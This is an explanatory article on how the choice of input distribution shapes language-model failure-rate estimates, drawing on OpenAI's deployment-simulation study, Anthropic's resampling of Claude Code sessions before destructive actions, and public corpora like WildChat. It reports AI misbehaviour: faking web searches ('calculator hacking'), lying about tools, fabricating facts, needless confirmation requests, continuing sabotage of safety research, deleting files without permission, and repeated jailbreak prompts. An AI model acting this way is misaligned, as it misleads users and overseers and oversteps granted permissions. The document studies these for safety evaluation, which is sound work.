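# Choosing the input distribution for a language model's failure rate

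## What a failure rate is measured over

A language model's failure rate is the probability that its response is a failure, averaged over a probability distribution of inputs called the reference distribution. Depending on the evaluator's concern, a failure might be giving working instructions for a poison gas, making a hateful remark, or claiming to have run a web search that never happened. Developers estimate failure rates before releasing a model, and outside auditors estimate them to compare models from different companies. The same model can fail about once in 100,000 inputs under one reference distribution and once in 100 under another.

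### From one response to a rate

To estimate a failure rate, an evaluator draws an input x from the reference distribution D. The input can be a lone question or a prefix, meaning a conversation up to and including a user message. The model M then writes a response y. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a safe response on one occasion and a harmful one on the next. The odds also depend on the system prompt s (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and on the decoding settings t, which govern how the model picks each word. A grader g, either another language model or a fixed rule, reads the input and the response and returns 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The evaluator repeats this many times and takes the average. In symbols:

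p(x) = Pr[ g(x, y) = 1 ], with y drawn from M( · | x, s, t )

R(D) = Σₓ D(x) · p(x)

Here M( · | x, s, t ) is the model's probability distribution over responses to x under those settings. The query-level failure probability p(x) is the chance that one sampled response to x counts as a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The failure rate R(D) is the sum of p(x) over all inputs, with each p(x) weighted by D(x), the probability of x under the reference distribution.

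For many inputs, p(x) is small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call p(x) query risk. They sent 313 plainly harmful questions to five small models with safety training, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When that model answered each question once, always picking the most likely next word, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. That 74.0% is a share of questions, so it is little guide to how often a typical answer is harmful. One response per input is enough to estimate R(D) without bias if the evaluator draws many inputs and uses the settings of the real deployment, but it is a poor way to learn which inputs are dangerous.

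The weights D(x) do a great deal of work. Suppose a model fails on ordinary queries once in 1,000,000 and on overtly harmful ones once in 100. Its failures per million queries then depend on the mix:

| Harmful share of D | Failures from ordinary queries | Failures from harmful queries | Failure rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | about 11 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 500 | about 501 |
| 100% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

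The model is the same in every row. In the top row, harmful queries are one in a thousand but produce ten of every eleven failures, so a forecaster needs to know their share far more precisely than the model's failure rate on ordinary queries. Doubling the failure rate on ordinary queries raises the total from 11 to 12, while doubling the share of harmful queries raises it to 21.

Real models show gaps of this size. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives two sets of figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In live ChatGPT traffic, graders flagged hateful content in 39 of every 100,000 responses. On OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, the figure was 5.7%, about 146 times as high. The ratio is above 1,200 for violent content but about 60 for sexual content. Sexual content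 was eight times as common as violent content in live traffic, yet violent content was two and a half times as common as sexual content on the Challenging Prompts. So an evaluator can't convert one rate into the other with a single multiplier and has to reweight the inputs instead.

### Why open-ended use supplies no distribution of its own

Software engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, observed that any non-trivial program has far too many input combinations to test, and that a one-bit difference can separate an input that works from one that fails. They therefore treated the inputs that reach a program as random draws, some more frequent than others, and called the specification of those inputs and their relative frequencies an operational profile. Testers pick test cases in proportion to the profile. In this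 tradition, a program's reliability is always relative to a particular pattern of use, so a reliability figure requires a stated profile, along with a definition of failure and a target failure level with a degree of confidence attached. In Musa and Ackerman's simplest model, failures accumulate in proportion to running time, and the model applies only while both the software and its profile stay unchanged.

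For conventional products, engineers could usually write the profile down. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa's overview on StickyMinds, describes a telephone service that forwards calls to wherever the subscriber is. The service's profile lists each operation with its probability. Handling fax calls made up 17% of use, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases. Musa reports that occurrence rates are seldom hard to find, because engineers can get them from data on a previous release or from the product's business case, and he thinks a rough profile is far better than none.

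An open-ended assistant has no such list, because a user can type anything and the number of possible conversations is practically unlimited. Grouping inputs by topic helps less than it did for the telephone engineers, who could assume that inputs of one class behave much alike. That assumption fails badly for language models. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocuous paraphrases of each harmful question and estimated p(x) for every one. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability was about 1 in 8 million on the original wording and 0.28 on the worst paraphrase. The worst of 25 paraphrases overstates the typical effect of rewording. Still, a profile that lists topics and their frequencies leaves the failure rate largely undetermined until somebody also decides how people phrase things.

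Usage also changes over time. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools, seasonal habits and changes in privacy settings among the causes. For the median category of misbehaviour, they found that rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI was also updating system prompts during those periods, so users' behaviour cannot explain all of the variation. They conclude that a forecast of this kind is conditional on the traffic sampled.

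The hardest problem is that the inputs depend on the model, because people respond to it. Users rewrite requests that the model refuses, and they bring longer programming jobs to a model that can manage long ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model and that users may take models into new settings as capabilities grow. In a long conversation the dependence is direct, since each input after the opening message contains the model's earlier replies. D in the formula therefore depends partly on M, and even extensive data about the previous model's users can't fully determine which inputs the next model will receive.

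This is an instance of what philosophers of probability call the reference-class problem. An event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and nothing about the event determines which class is the right one. A conversation about sleeping pills can belong to all chat traffic, to medical conversations, and to late-night conversations with people who mention insomnia. A failure may be a hundred times as common in the last class as in the first. A model therefore has no true failure rate until a class is specified. Evaluators can only choose the class that suits their decision and report which one they chose.

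### Three purposes and the distributions they imply

Evaluators mostly want a failure rate to forecast how often a model will fail after launch, to compare models, or to bound deliberate misuse. Each purpose implies a different target distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the model will receive in the situation the evaluator wants to describe. The evaluator samples from a reference distribution and tries to bring it as close to the target as possible.

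A launch forecast has the most definite target, which is the traffic a particular product will carry in a particular period after release. Williams and colleagues scored their GPT-5.4 forecasts against ChatGPT traffic from day 7 to day 21 after release. They excluded Enterprise accounts, API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. A forecast can be accurate for that traffic without predicting how often the model will fail in a product another company builds on it.

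Forecasters often multiply the rate by the volume of traffic to get the expected number of failures. A common small mistake is to confuse that number with the chance of at least one failure. At one failure per million queries and a million queries a day, the expected number is one a day. Angell and colleagues treat this as equivalent to at least one failure every day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Multiplying rate by volume approximates that chance well only when the product is much smaller than one.

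Models should be compared on the same inputs, but the choice of input distribution can change which model ranks higher. Suppose the model in the table above is compared with a rival that fails on 20 ordinary queries per million and one harmful query in 200. If 0.1% of queries are harmful, the original model is better, with 11 failures per million against the rival's 25. If 5% are harmful, the rival is better, with 269 against 501. The ranking flips when about 0.4% of queries are harmful. The target distribution should therefore be the traffic of whoever has to choose between the models, and a school and a forum for security researchers may rightly choose differently. When there is no particular chooser, as with a public ranking, separate rates for ordinary and harmful queries are more useful than one combined rate.

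Measuring misuse requires a different distribution, made up of the queries a person determined to make the model fail would send. Ordinary traffic contains too few such people to be very informative about them. The average failure rate over these queries is only part of the answer, because an attacker can retry. If each attempt succeeds one time in 100 and attempts are independent, 300 attempts succeed at least once with 95% probability. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast what they call worst-query risk, the highest p(x) among n queries. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions. They then tested how well a small sample of these predicted the worst case in a much larger one. Because real attackers learn from refusals and the simulated ones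 do not, a bound based on generated attacks holds only against people no more resourceful than the generator.

### Turns, conversations and users

An evaluator who samples from a service's logs has to choose whether to draw user turns (single messages from a user), conversations, or users with equal probability. Each choice can give a different distribution, even when the product, the period and the users are fixed.

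Suppose a service has 100 users. Ninety are light users who each hold one conversation of two turns, and ten are heavy users who each hold 20 conversations of ten turns. The model fails on 10 of every 100,000 responses to light users and 100 of every 100,000 responses to heavy users, perhaps because heavy users work on harder material. An evaluator who samples by conversation picks a random conversation and then a random turn from it, while one who samples by user picks a random user and then a random turn from all of that user's turns.

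| What the evaluator draws uniformly | Heavy users' share of the sample | Failures per 100,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 92% | 93 |
| Conversations | 69% | 72 |
| Users | 10% | 19 |

Sampling by turn, by user, and by conversation all give correct averages of p(x), with different weights. Sampling by turn suits questions about total harm, since every response counts once. Sampling by user suits questions about the typical person's experience, and it keeps a few very active accounts from dominating the result. Sampling by conversation gives a rate between the other two here, but it doesn't always.

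An evaluator can also report the share of users who encounter at least one failure, rather than the share of responses that fail. In the example, a heavy user with 200 turns has about an 18% chance of encountering one if failures are independent, and a light user has a 0.02% chance. Musa's overview describes a similar choice for conventional software. Engineers count failures per "natural unit", such as a telephone call, a transaction or a query, and choose the unit that matters to the customer.

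Published figures do not always use the same sampling unit. Williams and colleagues drew their ChatGPT sample uniformly by user turn. When they repeated the exercise on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, they drew conversations at random and had the new model rewrite only the last reply in each. The two results may differ because of the age of the data and the kind of people in it, but the change of sampling unit could also contribute, and their comparison does not separate these causes.

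### How much a clean result rules out

Evaluators often find no failures. The true rate could still be above zero, but the sample puts an upper limit on it. If the true rate is R, the probability that n independent samples contain no failures is (1 − R)^n, which is very close to e^(−nR) when R is small. Musa and Ackerman used this Poisson formula for software failures. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives nR = 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on R is about 3/n. At any higher rate, more than 95% of sets of n samples would contain at least one failure.

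With 100,000 clean samples, the limit is 0.003%, or 30 failures per million. The model in the first table, which fails 11 times per million under everyday traffic, would produce no failures in a test of that size about one time in three. Excluding a rate of 11 per million takes roughly 270,000 clean samples, and excluding one per million takes 3 million.

The 3/n limit holds only if a single failure would be noticed, which is a reasonable assumption when the grader knows what to look for. Searching for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described is harder. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably recognise a new kind only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds with a 5% chance of error overall. On about 700,000 samples, their threshold was 0.00286%, or roughly 20/n. The 3/n limit is about the same for 100,000 samples, so the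 harder search needed about seven times as much data. An imperfect grader also raises the 3/n limit, to 6/n if it catches only half of the failures.

Evaluators can easily lose independence without noticing. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts and samples 100 responses to each. The 100,000 responses come from only 1,000 independent draws from D. If one query in a thousand is harmful, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no harmful query, in which case the evaluator learns nothing from the extra responses about the inputs where most failures occur. The evaluator can therefore defend a limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Sampling many turns from the same few conversations causes a milder version of this problem.

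The limit also applies only to the mixture as a whole. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful queries, a sample of 100,000 contains only about 100 of them. When the sample shows no failures, the limit for harmful queries alone is therefore 3/100. A test that excludes any overall rate above 0.003% is compatible with a model that answers one in forty harmful queries.

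## Sampling from logged deployment traffic

Before a launch, the closest available approximation of the target distribution is a record of what people sent to the previous model. In June 2026 OpenAI researchers published a method called deployment simulation that uses such records. They take real conversations with a released model, delete the last reply, have the unreleased model write a new one, and count the failures. Williams and colleagues applied the method to traffic from four GPT-5-series releases and compared the forecasts with what happened after launch.

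### The five steps

Call the released model Y and the candidate X.

1. The evaluator draws user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one, the evaluator keeps the prefix and discards everything after it.
2. X writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet put on the list.
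4. The evaluator adds any new kinds to the list, settles on a grader for each kind, and freezes the graders. The share of simulated responses that a frozen grader flags is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, the evaluator runs the same graders on live traffic from X. The check covers whether a kind of failure turned up that the list lacked, whether each known rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the rates came.

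Williams and colleagues write X → Y for responses by X to prefixes from Y's deployment, so 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering people who were talking to GPT-5.2. In the symbols used earlier, three quantities matter:

- rate after launch: Σₓ D_X(x) · p_X(x)
- simulated rate: Σₓ D_Y(x) · p_X(x)
- previous model's rate: Σₓ D_Y(x) · p_Y(x)

D_Y is the distribution of prefixes in the old model's traffic, and D_X is the distribution the new model will receive. Deployment simulation runs the new model on prefixes from D_Y, which differs slightly from D_X. The natural alternative is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. That estimate comes from the old model as well as the old traffic, but it requires no extra computation and no artificial environment.

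Freezing the graders stops the team from adjusting its definition of failure after seeing the outcome. It also means the final check tests only how well the method predicts the graded rate, because GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's reasoning model of August 2025, graded the last response in every conversation, both simulated and live. If that grader misses half of all hateful responses, it halves both the forecast and the measured outcome, and the forecast still looks accurate.

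### Whose conversations the logs contain

The researchers studied ChatGPT traffic to the "Thinking" (reasoning) models of the GPT-5 series. They excluded users who had not agreed to the use of their data, Enterprise accounts, employee traffic, API traffic, Temporary Chats and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with attachments, but only because their pipeline could not process the attachments.

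The remaining traffic comes mostly from people who type text into the chat product on personal accounts and whose privacy settings permit this use. It largely excludes business users, software developers, and people who upload documents such as contracts or medical reports to ask about them. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

The exclusions could matter considerably if the excluded conversations fail at a different rate from the rest. Someone who opens a Temporary Chat may well be asking about something more sensitive than usual. Suppose the excluded conversations make up 30% of a product's traffic and fail three times as often as the rest. The product's true failure rate is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times the rate in the logs. The check after release cannot detect this gap, because the researchers filtered the live traffic in the same way.

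| Model that served the traffic | Date of the last user message | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

The four deployments give only three forecasts because each forecast needs an earlier deployment. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, and only the GPT-5.4 forecast was made before anyone on the team had looked at the outcome. Each forecast covers 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or sexual material, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

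At this sample size, estimates for the rarer categories are noticeably noisy. A category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 yields about 20 flagged responses in a sample of 200,000, and chance alone would typically move that count by four or five. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the method's lower limit as about one failure in 200,000 messages.

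### A new failure in old conversations

GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking. They later ran the audit in step 3 on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and concluded that it would have revealed the habit before release. Calculator hacking is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases.

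This case shows that conversations with an old model can reveal a failure in a new model that the old one never committed in them. GPT-5 had answered people's ordinary questions without this trick, but GPT-5.1 used it on the same kind of question. There would have been no particular reason to include those questions in a set of prompts collected from known failures.

This result is still thin evidence of how sensitive the audit is. The team ran the audit in retrospect on a fairly common behaviour, and they call the result limited. For GPT-5.4, they audited live conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour, which fits their prediction that none would occur at or above about 0.003% of responses. Neither case required the audit to find a rare failure.

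Detecting a failure is also easier than forecasting its rate. The team forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was the largest error in the GPT-5.4 study. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated and live environments, and they accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current pipeline.

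### How close the forecasts came

Across the 60 category-deployment pairs, the forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the realised rate. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5x, so if a category's true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000. It adds that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

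The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of change for 84% of the categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5x between one model and the next. It did better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts on the content categories where both were available. It was much less accurate on small changes. In the 27 content comparisons that Williams and colleagues list, it was right on 12 of the 13 large changes but only 8 of the 14 small ones, which is close to chance.

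The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are always common and others always rare. Graders flagged fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses and extremism in fewer than 5. Any forecast that puts the categories in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the outcome, including a forecast that nothing will change. On a logarithmic scale, the simulated rates correlate with GPT-5.4's published category rates at about 0.88, and GPT-5.2's old rates, used as a forecast of no change, correlate at about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5x for both.

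### The forecast that nothing will change

Williams and colleagues' primary hypothesis was that deployment simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than GPT-5.2's rates would. The data did not support it (p = 0.657). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The score is the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count is under the forecast. If a grader flags K of N live responses and the forecast was p, the score per response is

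−[ K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p) ] / N

and lower is better. The researchers took the difference in score between the two forecasts for each category and averaged the 20 differences. If neither forecast were better, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore tries every combination of signs, about a million of them, and reports the share that would favour the simulation at least as much as the real data did. Here that share was about two thirds.

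This score gives heavy weight to common categories. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts and by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, but the error on fabricated facts worsens the score more because they were nine times as common. That weighting is reasonable for anyone who cares about the total number of failures. Someone who worries mostly about rare and serious categories would want a different score.

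The paper offers two explanations for the result. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old rate was already a good forecast. The simulation pipeline also has some fixed bias, which matters most where the rate hasn't changed. If the true rate stays at 50 and the simulation is always a third too low, it forecasts 33, while reusing the old rate gives exactly 50. The data fit this account. The simulation had the smaller multiplicative error in 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed by less than 1.5x, and in 8 of the 11 where it changed by at least 1.5x.

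The 8 of 11 deserves some caution, because nobody knows before release which categories will turn out to have moved. What a developer does know is where the simulation predicts a large change. There were eight categories in which the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's rate by at least 1.5x (rates per 100,000 responses):

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live | Closer forecast |
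|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | simulation |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | simulation |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | simulation |
| Stating that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | simulation |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | old rate |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | old rate |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | old rate |
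| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | old rate |

With the categories selected this way, the simulation does better than the old rate in four and worse in four. In the bottom three rows, it forecast a clear improvement, but the rate went up. Eight categories from a single release are too few to settle much. Still, the threefold rise in lying about tools is the kind of warning a developer would most want, and the old rate could not have provided it. On this evidence, I would take a forecast rise more seriously than a forecast fall, since the pipeline's large errors were mostly underestimates.

 

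All nine of the GPT-5.4 forecasts that missed by more than 1.5x were too low.

A developer can also remove some of a constant bias by simulating the old model as well as the new one, then multiplying the old model's live rate by the ratio of the simulated rates. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's live rate was 56.0. The corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 is 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is closer than 36.5 to the actual rate of 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, the correction makes the forecast worse, changing it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the actual rate was 11.4. Over the nine content categories with published figures, the correction reduces the typical error only from about 1.5x to 1.4x.

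### The preregistration and its revisions

The team filed its hypotheses, its scoring rule and its numerical forecasts on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, so that readers could see what it had committed to in advance. The record has three stages. Williams and colleagues report the comparison with the old rates at each of them:

| Stage | Categories where simulation scored better | Mean score difference (negative favours simulation) | p |
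|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed 6 March | 11 of 20 | +0.000048 | 0.642 |
| Revised forecasts filed 20 April | 12 of 20 | −0.000078 | 0.199 |
| Corrected inputs, after the outcome | 11 of 20 | +0.000032 | 0.657 |

After GPT-5.4's release, the team made its simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The categories, hypotheses, measurement window and tests stayed the same. Nobody on the team looked at the outcome data until 21 April, so the new forecasts were blind to the outcome, although the team made them after deployment. The March dates are also slightly inconsistent. The paper places the first filing before the release, but the measurement window opened on 12 March, defined as seven days after release, which puts the release on 5 March.

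After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The other was a transcription error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The new rate was 322.3, so the wrong figure made the old rate look like a poor forecast. Correcting this number accounts for nearly all of the difference between the second and third rows of the table. The hypothesis failed at every stage, so the error did not change the conclusion, but it shows how much one common category can affect an average over 20 categories.

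The paper reports the corrected figures in its main text, although the April figures were more favorable. The April forecasts are the real test of the method, and the final row is the best estimate of how well it performed.

### Choosing the time window

An evaluator also has to decide how far back to sample. A long window covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal variation, but a short, recent one is more likely to resemble the traffic on launch day. Williams and colleagues chose long windows and later thought that recent data might have been better.

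They reached that view by tracking each category's rate week by week within a single deployment and comparing that variation with the change from one deployment to the next. They dropped weeks with less than half the usual sample and left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. The median category varied more within a deployment than between deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was larger, so the biggest changes did tend to come with new models. Fresher prefixes would not remove any variation caused by system-prompt updates, but running the simulation with the current system prompt might.

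The GPT-5.2 traffic in the study ends on 31 January, 33 days before the implied release of GPT-5.4 and 40 days before the measurement window opened. It also includes Christmas and the New Year, when people presumably use a chatbot somewhat differently. A service as busy as ChatGPT could collect 200,000 conversations in the last week before a launch. A small service might need months to collect that many, so it would have to accept either stale inputs or a noisier estimate from fewer conversations.

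Developers can use the released model to test which window of logged traffic suits their own product. They can forecast the model's failure rate for a given week from the previous week, month and quarter of traffic, and see which forecast comes closest to the actual rate.

### Prefixes written to an older model

Logged prefixes are off-policy, a reinforcement learning term for data generated by a different decision-maker from the one under study. The candidate model did not write the earlier replies in the conversation, so the user's later messages respond to another model's replies.

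Suppose a person asks the old model for help with a lock, the old model refuses, and the person rewrites the request as a scene in a novel. The log contains the rewritten request with the refusal above it. A candidate model that would have answered the plain question would never have received the second message in real use, and it might have failed one turn earlier. The simulation can still sample the first message as a separate prefix, so it can capture that earlier failure. But the mix of first requests and second attempts still depends on how the old model responded.

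Earlier replies can also influence the candidate directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview reports that external testers found no case of it sabotaging AI safety research when it started fresh. When they gave it a transcript that already contained small acts of sabotage, an early version actively continued them in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. Few real conversations contain anything like that, and the testers warned against reading the figures as deployment rates. But the results show that a model's failure probability can depend heavily on what an earlier assistant has written.

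For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the effect seems moderate. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfectly faithful environment, the old prefixes alone would have produced a worst error of about 2.5x for GPT-5.4. This estimate covers one step between closely related models, and they warn against taking it as evidence that the method would still work after a large jump in capabilities. For example, if the new model can book flights and the old one could not, the logs will contain few requests to book flights.

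### Why only one response

Deployment simulation generates a single response per prefix. Simulating more turns would require another language model to write the user's next message, because the real user never saw the candidate's reply. This would introduce the weaknesses of synthetic users, and the method's main attraction is that it uses real ones. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

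Sampling one response per prefix still covers long conversations, because the evaluator samples user turns from every position. But it misses failures that build up through the candidate's own earlier replies. A model that grows a little more flattering with each turn may look fine when it writes only turn 30 of a conversation that a more restrained model conducted. This problem may plausibly have affected the forecast for emotional reliance, the category for responses that encourage unhealthy dependence on the assistant. The forecast was 10.6 per 100,000 and the outcome was 32.1. The paper offers no evidence that testing a single turn caused the gap, and the old rate of 12.6 was nearly as far off.

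### Who can use the logs

The main practical limit on this method is that only the company that holds private traffic has access to it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot repeat their strongest test. Outsiders also lack the model's full reasoning trace, which the OpenAI graders read when judging dishonest behaviour. Auditors can resample public conversations instead, but the results are less accurate.

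Like the big developers, a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually has its own record of what its customers typed, subject to its contracts and privacy promises. Those logs come from the deployment the company cares about, unlike OpenAI's ChatGPT sample. A hospital choosing between two models for a patient helpline would learn more from 5,000 of its own conversations than from a forecast based on consumer chat, at least about failures common enough to appear in that many.

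Replaying private conversations also requires protecting users' identities. The OpenAI team automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information before using the data, and it published only aggregate rates. The consent rule affects the statistics too, because a company that changes its default setting changes which users appear in its logs. Its failure rates may then change even if the model hasn't.

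OpenAI now uses the method routinely. Its system card for GPT-5.5 reports rates from resampling the final turn of recent GPT-5.4 traffic, and cautions that both the traffic and the company's internal processing drift over time. The GPT-5.6 card separates forecasts from ChatGPT traffic and forecasts from internal traffic, which the ChatGPT study excluded. For GPT-5.5, the researchers started from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, sampled uniformly from those for which they had the complete state of the code. That condition is another filter, and sessions whose code is easy to reconstruct may differ from the rest.

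### Resampling from the moment before a failure

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched its logs of internal sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, for cases where a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files, killing running jobs or forcing changes onto a code repository. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 each choose a single next action. A language model then judged whether each chosen action was destructive.

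This is a sample of known failures, so the resulting rate is far higher than the deployment rate. Suppose an agent faces a dangerous situation once in 1,000 actions, acts destructively in 40% of those situations, and never does so elsewhere. Its rate in ordinary use is 0.04%, but its rate when resampled from the moments before its past failures is 40%. The evaluator has replaced the weight D(x) with one proportional to D(x) · p(x), which gives more weight to inputs on which the logged model failed more often. Anthropic found rates below 50% even in these contexts, which suggests that the actions were often a matter of chance.

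Selecting transcripts in which a model failed also biases comparisons between models. Transcripts in which Opus 4.6 failed are, by construction, difficult for Opus 4.6, so a different model would tend to look better on them even if it were no safer overall. To address this, Anthropic collected failures from both Opus 4.6 and several versions of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on which model had written the transcripts. The ranking therefore looks fairly secure for situations of this kind, but the gap between the two models has no single value that applies to everyday use.

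Anthropic's sample is much more efficient for comparing models on a known failure, because every transcript leads up to a point where something went wrong. But it cannot be used to estimate how often those points occur, and a new model may reach dangerous points that no old transcript contains. The uniform sample is better for estimating a failure rate that someone intends to multiply by next month's traffic.

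## Sampling from public chat corpora

Evaluators outside the company that runs a model can't resample its private logs, but they can resample conversations that other people agreed to publish. Two of the largest collections are WildChat, which holds conversations with OpenAI's models on a free research website, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which holds conversations with 25 models on a site for comparing chatbots. Evaluators follow the same procedure developers use on their own logs, but the reference distribution is what visitors to a research website typed, mostly in 2023 and 2024. The forecast is therefore accurate only to the extent that those visitors resemble the model's future users.

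### Who came and what they agreed to

For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service for AI demonstrations. One passed messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4. Anyone could use them for free and without an account, but visitors had to accept an agreement on data collection and sharing, then confirm in a second window that the team could publish their data.

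Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the conversations in *LMSYS-CHAT-1M* on a free website that also required no registration. Visitors could talk to one model, choose two models to compare, or put a question to two anonymous models and say which answered better. They consented by accepting the site's terms of use. The default model was Vicuna, an open model from the same group. Its 13-billion-parameter version answered 49% of the conversations, while GPT-4 answered 0.7%.

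| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Models that answered | GPT-3.5 (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, mostly open ones |
| Distinct IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| English share of turns | 53% | 78% |
| User turns flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.1% | 3.1% (from a sample of 1,000) |
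| Timestamps | yes | no |
| User identifier | scrambled (hashed) IP address | none |

As the last two rows show, LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps, so an evaluator cannot restrict the sample to a later period or check whether the traffic changed. It also has no user identifiers, so an evaluator cannot estimate the share of users who meet a failure, or tell whether 500 identical prompts came from 500 people or from one script. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals in both corpora, groups WildChat conversations by hashed address when estimating uncertainty. Because LMSYS-Chat-1M lacks user identifiers, the study groups its conversations by nearly identical prompts instead.

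### What each way in did to the traffic

WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's paid models. The team suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of budget, so the corpus has only GPT-3.5 conversations from those months. Because the service was free and required no account, it also suited people who wanted to run a script over thousands of records, and later versions of the corpus contain a great deal of this scripted use.

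The audience also depended on the hosting site and on who shared the link. Zhao and colleagues think most visitors probably came from the IT community, and note that people shared the address in several Reddit forums. They expected this to produce many coding questions. In their sample of 1,000 conversations, however, only 6.7% of the English ones opened with a coding request, while 61.9% opened with a request for assistance or creative writing. A different classifier, discussed below, found roughly twice as much programming, so topic shares from two classifiers are a poor basis for comparing two corpora.

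Anonymity probably attracted people who wanted content they would not request from a service that knew their name. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors over the corpus. At least one flagged 10.5% of user turns, and both flagged 3.7%. The researchers checked the disputed cases by hand and judged most of them toxic, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Of the user turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual. Part of this traffic comes from a few persistent users. One long jailbreak prompt (a text written to talk a model out of its restrictions) appears 3,903 times but was sent by only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each.

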